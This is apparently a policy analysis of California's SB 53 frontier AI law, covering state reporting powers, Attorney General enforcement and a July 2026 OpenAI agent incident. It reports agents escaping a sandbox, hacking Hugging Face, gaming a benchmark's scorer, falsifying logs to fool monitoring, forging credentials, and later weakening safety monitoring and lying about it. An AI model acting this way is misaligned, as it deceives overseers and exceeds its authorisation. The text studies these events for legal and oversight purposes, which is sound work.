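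The center has other new work. The same budget proposal included two positions for a playbook on AI and cybersecurity that a separate 2025 law requires. In August, the Governor of California (2026) listed the center's expanded role as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence among the administration's recent steps. These projects could bring in people with useful skills, but they could also draw the center's attention away from SB 53.

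### What OES cannot do

SB 53 gives OES no express power to make a developer answer questions, hand over documents, admit inspectors or fix a problem. OES can ask for more information, but the developer can decline. OES has emergency powers under other state laws, but SB 53 does not connect them to the reports OES receives.

OES also cannot write general rules about reporting. SB 53 expressly lets it adopt only regulations that accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's. It has no express authority to issue a binding rule that defines discovery, settles whether a 24-hour disclosure replaces the ordinary report, or sets minimum contents for internal-use summaries. OES could still publish informal advice, and many companies would probably follow it to avoid a dispute.

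These limits fit poorly with one of the law's aims. California State Assembly committee staff wrote in a September 2025 analysis that the reporting system would ensure that severe events "are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". SB 53 lets OES track the incidents that developers report but gives it few ways to address them.

OES also has little ability to check what it receives. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The criticism applies especially to internal-use summaries, because OES has no right to see the assessments behind them. A large developer risks a penalty for failing to report or making a false statement, but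 the penalty deters less if the state is unlikely to find out.

The Governor has since asked for ways to fill some of these gaps. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, directed the Government Operations Agency to consult OES and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws within two months. The agency had to consider whether large developers should have independent auditors working inside their labs, whether outside bodies should verify the risk assessments that companies file, and whether to widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

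The recommendations that followed in November would widen incident reporting, give the state emergency shutdown powers, and let it cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The Governor did not specify when announcing them whether OES or another office would hold these powers.

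## Did the July 2026 OpenAI intrusion have to be reported?

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, but the question is closer than the Office of Emergency Services (OES) has suggested. Nobody was hurt, so three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply. The remaining kind, a model deceiving its own developer, does not require injury, and two reports from August 2026 contain evidence that fits much of its wording.

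### The intrusion and the warning signs

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and kept each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. On July 8, some agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software. From July 11 to 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data and code.

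*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI never meant to exist, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for a legislative hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

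Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff found the connection on July 20, and the company disclosed it voluntarily the next day. But the staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | June 10 |
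| June 27 | Suspicious network scanning, which responders traced to a hacking test; they decided that the test could continue | July 12 |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software service; OpenAI took it offline, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 | July 20 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems | August 3 |
| July 20 | Evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face breach | August 4 |

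The last column gives the date by which OpenAI would have had to report to OES if its staff had discovered a critical safety incident on the day in that row. Only a report about the events of May would have been due before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It estimates that its current monitoring, which checks the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

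### Why three kinds of incident do not apply

Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was injured in July, so this category would not have applied even if the agents had reached a model's weights.

Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The agents' conduct matches two items in the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. Stolen data and code could in principle count toward that total, although *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm as limited.

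Loss of control seems to be the category that fits best. At the August hearing, OpenAI witness John Lindsay told legislators that the term has technical and legal meanings, which depend partly on whether humans could contain what the model did. Those distinctions don't affect whether SB 53 required a report here, because a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to bring out the deception. If a model escaped from a hacking test and injured someone, its developer would still have to report it. Some accounts cite a much broader exclusion to explain why the event was not reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation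 OpenAI was running.

### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

An incident falls into this category only if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

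When Arnold and Llerena reviewed these conditions in July, they were unsure whether the models had deceived anyone. The agents had gotten around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But they might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

The August reports show that some of the agents disguised their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. To get past it, the agents developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contain such substitutions. All the substitutions the investigators noticed were small tests,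 but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI's own review also found models trying to erase or alter their outputs and message logs.

In every case the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about falsifying records was about the grading program rather than people, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. But OpenAI's staff use the program's scores to learn what a model can do, so a falsified record that fools the program also misleads them. A developer could reply that the models were fooling the program and not the company, but that argument is not very convincing.

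The scorer was less clearly part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". A program that checks for cheating seems to be a form of monitoring, but OpenAI had not turned on the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The two reports also seem to differ on whether the falsification worked. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts they received, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Whether the falsification worked may not matter, because the law refers to the techniques a model uses and their purpose, and does not expressly require the techniques to succeed.

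The agents also used tricks that were clearly aimed at OpenAI's security controls. In late June, one of them obtained administrator access to the internal software service with a forged credential. In July, another stored its own software there under the name of a trusted file. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", so a court would have to decide whether fooling a computer system counts. If it does, many sophisticated attacks by a model on its developer's own systems would meet the first two conditions.

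The exclusion for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena noted that the test, ExploitGym, was designed to measure hacking ability rather than deception, and the August evidence supports them. Many of the tasks were impossible by accident, and OpenAI had not set them to see whether its models would cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the earlier misconduct also happened during training, outside any evaluation.

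Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining condition, about catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They wrote that better hacking skills increase the harm an agent could cause, but so do most improvements in AI models. The intrusion caused no injuries and little financial damage, which is far less than the mass harm the statute describes.

The later findings strengthen the case on this point but don't settle it. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, and hundreds of agents had carried out a smaller attack together. So it is reasonable to think the risk of a larger attack is greater than it seemed before July.

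But the statute requires the manner of the deception to demonstrate the increased risk, and a few falsified test commands are much weaker evidence of that risk than the hacking is. The law also does not specify the baseline for the increase, which could be earlier models or the developer's previous estimate. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, although that would be some of the most useful evidence here.

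OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. This is a fairly weak argument against reporting, because SB 53 also covers models used only in-house, and the agents in July ran without those safeguards.

The deception is therefore much easier to establish now than it was in July, but whether the catastrophic risk condition was met is still debatable. A company could decide in good faith that it had nothing to report, but a cautious one would have filed anyway, since a report takes only a few lines and is exempt from public records requests.

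### What OES told the Legislature

Two Assembly committees questioned the companies and OES on August 10. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director who runs OES's Homeland Security Division, said that the OpenAI event "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53 (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had asked whether any reports had come through the portal. Snow replied that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but he did not say whether it had received a report.

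Snow described the companies' disclosures as voluntary. He said the state's cybersecurity center had, after the incidents, briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties and was still establishing standard procedures for handling reports. The law had been in force for more than seven months by then. He also said OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators on any needed changes.

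Neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned deception in this exchange. Bauer-Kahan listed the law's thresholds as computing power, spending, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. The committee's background paper describes reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Both descriptions leave out deception, the only category that could have covered the event. OES may have considered it privately, but Snow did not explain how the office reached its conclusion.

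He was also speaking before the two August reports came out. OpenAI, which held the evidence, was less definite than OES about the incident's legal status. Lindsay told the same hearing that the company was still finishing its investigation and that he could not give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the incident. He offered to discuss the question with the committee afterward.

OES later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why the law excludes this incident. Snow had told legislators that the incident differed from the cyber threats he usually briefs them on because no human had directed the attack.

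Bauer-Kahan said more broadly that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", though she did not accuse a particular company of breaking the law. She suggested that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful to the state than anything it would receive under SB 53. She was probably right about this incident, since OpenAI published a technical report of more than 30 pages, while a report to OES needs only four items.

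### Who decides whether an incident qualifies?

The developer first decides whether to report an incident, and if it decides not to, OES may never learn that reporting was in question. Arnold and Llerena object that this defeats the purpose of the law. It often takes an investigation to determine whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident shows greater risk, yet the company must decide both before it owes the state even a short report.

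Whether the July intrusion had to be reported depended partly on transcripts that only OpenAI held. Wijk and colleagues saw some of the transcripts because OpenAI invited them to investigate. The company chose the period they would study, agreed with them on seven questions, and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators thought OpenAI had been very forthcoming, but SB 53 gives OES no right to demand the same access, so OES had to form its view from whatever the companies chose to share.

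SB 53 does not make OES's view binding on anyone. The Attorney General, who announced an investigation into the intrusion, could disagree, and a court would decide any claim that the company should have reported it. OES's public position could still influence other developers, because a company with a similar incident can now cite it as a reason not to report. OES could limit this influence by explaining how it applied each condition, especially the one about catastrophic risk.

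Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well in this case, but the circumstances were unusual. Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept the breach itself secret. Other incidents took longer to become public. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. OpenAI had not previously disclosed that incident. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that her company reviewed 141,000 of its test logs only after OpenAI's announcement, and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems.

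Guru added that one of the models involved in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model, so reporting that model's part would have been optional, no matter how serious the harm. She suggested that legislators consider whether the computing threshold is still right, now that less capable models can also do dangerous things.

### The October 2026 disclosure

On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. Unless somebody was hurt, only the deception category could apply. The case with the false denial fits that category better than the July intrusion does in some respects, because the agent weakened actual monitoring, misled its developer about it, and was following routine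 instructions rather than taking a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could answer that the agent thought it had permission and lied only afterward, so it did not use deception to get around the monitoring. The other case may not have involved deception. In both cases, whether the condition about catastrophic risk is met depends on why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, so it is hard to say whether the law required a report.

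### Proposals to change the law

In an August 21 LinkedIn post, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The monitoring would focus on conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

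The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly fall within that description. The October cases might not, because the agents weakened OpenAI's own monitoring rather than another organization's security. The description would also exclude an agent that took over only its developer's systems, even though that could be an important warning. Companies could also monitor for incidents without telling the state about them, so legislators would still need to decide which ones companies must report.

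OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and its change of position has attracted some suspicion. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, warns that the new duties could burden smaller developers and create a "moat" around established companies, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary. The concern applies more to continuous monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, than to short incident reports. Legislators could limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, as they did with the safety framework.

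Arnold and Llerena would widen the reporting duty to cover model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they would require companies to report events that reveal something unexpected, show advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. To limit the burden on companies, they would accept a simple notice during an incident and a fuller account afterward. They would also let the agency that receives the reports investigate incidents and adjust the rules as it learns which events matter.

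This approach would address the main problem the July intrusion exposed. OpenAI would not have had to decide whether its agents were deceptive before reporting that they had escaped a sandbox and entered another company's systems. The approach would also produce more reports, including some about events that turn out to be trivial, and OES would need enough staff to sort them.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because that bill covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but it could not have relied on the absence of injuries. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, says the older bill would also have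 let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to do more to prevent a loss of control.

New York's original bill was also broader. A spokesman for its author told Winshell in 2025 that the bill could cover events that had not yet led to harm. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it is equally doubtful whether the July intrusion would count as one under their laws.

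A smaller fix would be to restore the July 2025 wording on deception, which did not require evidence of increased catastrophic risk. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the intrusion.

None of these proposals has become law. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the Legislature's August 31 deadline for passing most bills in 2026. A related bill, SB 813, passed the Assembly 67 to 6 on August 30 and has since become law. It covers independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. But LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows that the bill adds a chapter to the Government Code, while SB 53's list of incidents is in the Business and Professions Code. In November, Governor Newsom was still recommending that the state widen incident reporting. A bill to do so would have to start in the legislative session that opens on December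 7, 2026.

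## How does the Attorney General find and punish a violation?

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. But incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), so the Attorney General has to find most violations by investigating or learn of them from employees, published documents or the press. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July intrusion, the complaint's caption cited two older California laws, not SB 53.

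### What the penalty covers

The penalty is in section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code. It applies to a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that SB 53 requires, or produces one that falls short of the requirements
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its safety framework
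- fails to report a critical safety incident in the way the law requires
- fails to follow its own framework

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The California Legislature did not explain how to measure severity or count violations. If a developer left a model on the market for 60 days without a safeguard it had promised in its framework, the state could argue that this was one violation or 60, with a maximum penalty of $1 million or $60 million. A large frontier developer and its affiliates together have revenues above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

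SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false statements. It does not protect a company that misreads its own framework or fails to report an incident, although a court could impose a smaller penalty if the company acted in good faith.

The penalty section does not cover every duty in SB 53. It omits a developer's duty to keep the full text of any published document it redacts for five years, even though that text could be important evidence. It also omits retaliation against whistleblowers. The employee can sue the company instead, and a court can award attorney's fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. Once the employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

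Section 22757.15 provides only for monetary penalties. It does not mention court orders, so an Attorney General who wants a judge to order a company to follow its framework has to rely on another law.

### The gap for smaller developers

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's penalty applies only to large ones. Suppose a company earned $300 million last year and has trained a model above the computing threshold. If it hid an incident in which the model escaped its control and injured someone, it would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek that penalty. Nor could the Attorney General seek it against a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk or publishes no report on a new model.

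This could matter for a start-up with wealthy investors, because investment does not count as revenue. Such a company could buy enough computing power to train a frontier model long before it sold much. The Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That is a good reason to spare them the longer documents, but a weak reason to exempt them from the penalty for concealing an injury.

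The Attorney General may be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law against small developers. That law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California courts often let a plaintiff treat a violation of another statute as the unlawful practice. SB 53 also preserves remedies under existing law. The penalties would be much smaller, however. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. A small developer could also argue that legislators deliberately limited penalties to large companies, and a court would have to decide whether the state can still seek them under the older law.

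### What OES can pass on

How easily the Attorney General can find a violation depends on who holds the evidence.

| Possible violation | Who holds the evidence | Can the Attorney General see it without help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate framework or model report | Anyone who visits the developer's website | Yes |
| Missing or inadequate internal-use summary | OES and the developer | No |
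| Unreported incident | The developer, and sometimes a victim | Rarely |
| False statement about risk or compliance | The public has the statement; the developer has the facts | Only the statement |
| Failure to follow the framework | The public has the framework; the developer has most of the facts | In part |

SB 53 lets OES send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which presumably include the Attorney General's Department of Justice. Before sending a report, OES must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. OES does not have to share reports or alert the Attorney General to a possible violation, even if a report arrives months after the incident.

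OES may not be able to tell that a report is late. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but the report has to give only the date of the incident, not the date of discovery. OES could make missed deadlines much easier to notice by asking for the discovery date on its form. If the developer never reports the incident, OES has nothing to pass on to the Attorney General.

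The clause on sharing reports does not mention internal-use summaries or forbid OES to share them, but OES must restrict them to "personnel with a specific need to know". A state lawyer investigating a false summary would seem to have that need. OES could argue that "personnel" means its own staff, or that legislators deliberately left the summaries out of the sharing clause.

This uncertainty makes a missing summary hard for the Attorney General to detect. Suppose a developer tells OES that it will send summaries every six months, then sends nothing for nine months. Only OES and the developer know both the schedule and that nothing arrived. OES could tell the Attorney General that a summary seems overdue without revealing anything confidential about the company's models, and SB 53 neither requires nor forbids this. The developer might still have done nothing wrong, because it owes a summary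 only if it has assessed the risk. The Attorney General would have to ask the company whether it had.

An inadequate summary is harder to detect than a missing one. To know that a summary left out a serious risk, somebody has to compare it with the full assessment, and SB 53 gives neither office a right to see that assessment. The Attorney General could demand it in an investigation but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

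### Employees as a source of cases

Covered employees can supply that reason by reporting to the Attorney General, either directly or through the state's whistleblower hotline, which the office runs.

A safety researcher who worked on a risk assessment, for example, might learn that the summary for OES left out its main finding. SB 53 protects the researcher if they tell the Attorney General, but it does not list OES as a protected recipient. The Attorney General would then have the accusation and OES would have the summary, so the two offices would need to cooperate to check the accusation against the summary. The law lets the Attorney General send whistleblowers' reports to other state agencies, but it is much less clear that OES can send the summary to the Attorney General.

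An engineer who notices a violation but whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents is not a covered employee and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An outside evaluator who tests models under contract may not count as an employee at all.

The anonymous channel that large developers must run for covered employees could also produce evidence. The developer must give an employee who raises a concern monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. If the Attorney General later investigates, these records could show when senior managers learned of a problem, which would help a court judge whether a reassuring public statement was made in good faith.

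### The Midas Project's allegation

Outsiders can find some violations by comparing a company's framework with its report on a new model. In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made this comparison and accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

The dispute concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

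OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

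The ambiguity might help OpenAI in court, because a judge could hesitate to penalize a company for a reasonable reading of its own document. But OpenAI wrote the document, and if vague wording always favored the developer, companies would have a reason to write vague frameworks. The clarification in the safety report does not settle the matter either. OpenAI had to publish and justify a new version only if the clarification materially changed the framework rather than explaining what it already meant.

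OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about how autonomous the model was. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The published documents don't contain enough information to resolve the disagreement. An investigator would need the test results, OpenAI's internal discussions, and enough technical knowledge to judge the quality of the tests.

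Bonta planned to get that expertise by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists" as his office prepared to enforce California's recent AI laws, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the allegation.

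Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues more broadly that companies tend not to keep commitments that would delay a release, and objects that companies write the standards they are judged by. This seriously limits SB 53's penalties, because the Attorney General can enforce the promises in a company's framework but cannot require stronger ones.

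### The investigation of OpenAI

Under other California law, the Attorney General can issue subpoenas during an investigation, before filing a lawsuit, and ask a court to enforce them. SB 53 does not give the office any new power to demand documents.

Bonta used this power after the July intrusion. He announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

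During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. SB 53 did not necessarily require the company to report any of them to OES.

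Even so, Bonta says OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The state alleges in a lawsuit that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and answered the subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the allegations are accurate, even an office with subpoena power can struggle to learn what happened inside a developer.

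### The lawsuit

The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco Superior Court. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

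The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on ending public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a community shares, but it does not cite SB 53. Reports on the case by Xinhua, Lecher, and Johnson (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*) do not mention an SB 53 claim either. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law, and the caption would look the same.

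The remedies probably explain much of the choice. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works, and SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if the court instead counted a violation for each person OpenAI misled, as California courts have sometimes done in other consumer cases.

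The older laws also let the state avoid some of SB 53's narrow definitions, so Bonta does not need to prove under them that the July intrusion was a critical safety incident. Some of the allegations would still support a claim under SB 53. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". That resembles the deception category of critical safety incident, although the state would also have to meet that category's condition about catastrophic risk.

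OpenAI's framework is a more promising basis for an SB 53 claim, because a developer can violate its framework without having an incident to report. Shortly after the intrusion, Calvin and Johnston said that the models involved seemed to meet the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, its highest. Calvin noted that the framework requires safeguards for such a model before development can continue, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". To prove an SB 53 violation on this basis, the state would have to show that those policies were part of the framework and that the models had reached the level that requires the safeguards.

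OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to address it since July, including through detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. Similar problems at other companies do not refute the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, but it is fair to ask whether the state should also be investigating those companies.

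Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks the same court to restrain all five and argues that none has a realistic plan to prevent harm from its models. The rule that only the Attorney General may sue does not block this case, because it applies only to SB 53's penalties. Private groups can therefore ask a judge to restrain a developer's conduct, but they cannot seek a penalty when a developer fails to file an incident report.

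Attorney General Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty under section 22757.15, and no company appears to have paid one. He could still add an SB 53 claim if evidence from the OpenAI case supports it.

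## What can the annual anonymized reports reveal?

Three annual reports, the first due around January 1, 2027, will give the public official information about how SB 53 is working. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) will report on critical safety incidents, the Attorney General on whistleblower disclosures, and the Department of Technology on whether the law's definitions need updating. The incident totals will probably be too small to reveal much about AI safety, and a total of zero would be especially hard to interpret.

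### What each office must report

| | OES | Attorney General | Department of Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents that it has reviewed | Anonymized and aggregated information about covered employees' reports that it has reviewed | Recommendations on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer |
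| Must leave out | Anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits | The same, plus anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality | SB 53 lists nothing |
| Recipients | Legislature and Governor | Legislature and Governor | Legislature |
| Must the office post it online? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

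The OES and Attorney General reports each cover what the office has reviewed since its previous report, so the totals will not match calendar years exactly. If a developer discovers an incident on December 20 and reports it on January 4, OES would probably count it in the following year's total.

The California Legislature told the Department of Technology to act "on or before" January 1, 2027, but told the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General to produce reports "beginning" on that date. Those two offices might argue that they can finish their reports later in the year. The Legislature's official tracker lists January 1 as the due date for all three.

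None of the reports appears to have come out early. In August 2026, the Legislative Data Center showed no filing from OES (tracked in *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), the Attorney General (tracked in *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), or the Department of Technology. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* web page also listed nothing on SB 53.

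The public should be able to read all three annual reports. SB 53 makes the offices submit them under *Government Code section 9795*, which requires a state agency to post such reports on its own website. The exemption from public records requests covers the incident and whistleblower reports that the offices receive, not the annual reports they write.

Each legislator gets a summary of at most one page and has to ask for the full text, so OES would need to explain on that page how to interpret a very small total. The Assembly may also send the reports to a committee. In June, it sent a Department of Technology report on digital identity to the privacy committee, which also handled SB 53, according to the California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026).

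The first reports could influence new AI safety legislation, which Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Opponents of a broader reporting duty could cite a low total as evidence that the state does not need one.

The Department of Technology's report should be the most open of the three because it deals with definitions rather than companies' secrets. The department collected public comments through an online form and may publish them with the submitters' names, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Published comments could show which companies want the law to cover fewer developers.

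The department reviews only comments that arrived before June 1, 2026, more than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It must still assess recent developments itself, but SB 53 requires its advice on only three definitions. "Critical safety incident" is not one of them, so the department has no duty to say whether events like the July intrusion should be reportable.

### The problem of small numbers

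SB 53 does not define "anonymized and aggregated". Anonymizing information ordinarily means removing names and other identifying details, and aggregating it means combining individual cases into totals. The law does not specify whether OES must only remove a company's name or also prevent readers from working out which company it is.

Totals hide individuals fairly well when there are thousands of cases, but OES may have only one or two cases from a handful of companies. Many statistical agencies withhold any count below a fixed minimum, often around ten, and if OES adopted that rule, it might never publish a count.

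In this invented example, six companies are large frontier developers, and OES reviews two critical safety incidents in a year. In March, a company called Alder loses control of a model that runs warehouse robots, and a worker breaks an arm. Newspapers name Alder. In September, a model at another company, Birch, falsifies monitoring records during routine work, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Only Birch and OES know about this incident.

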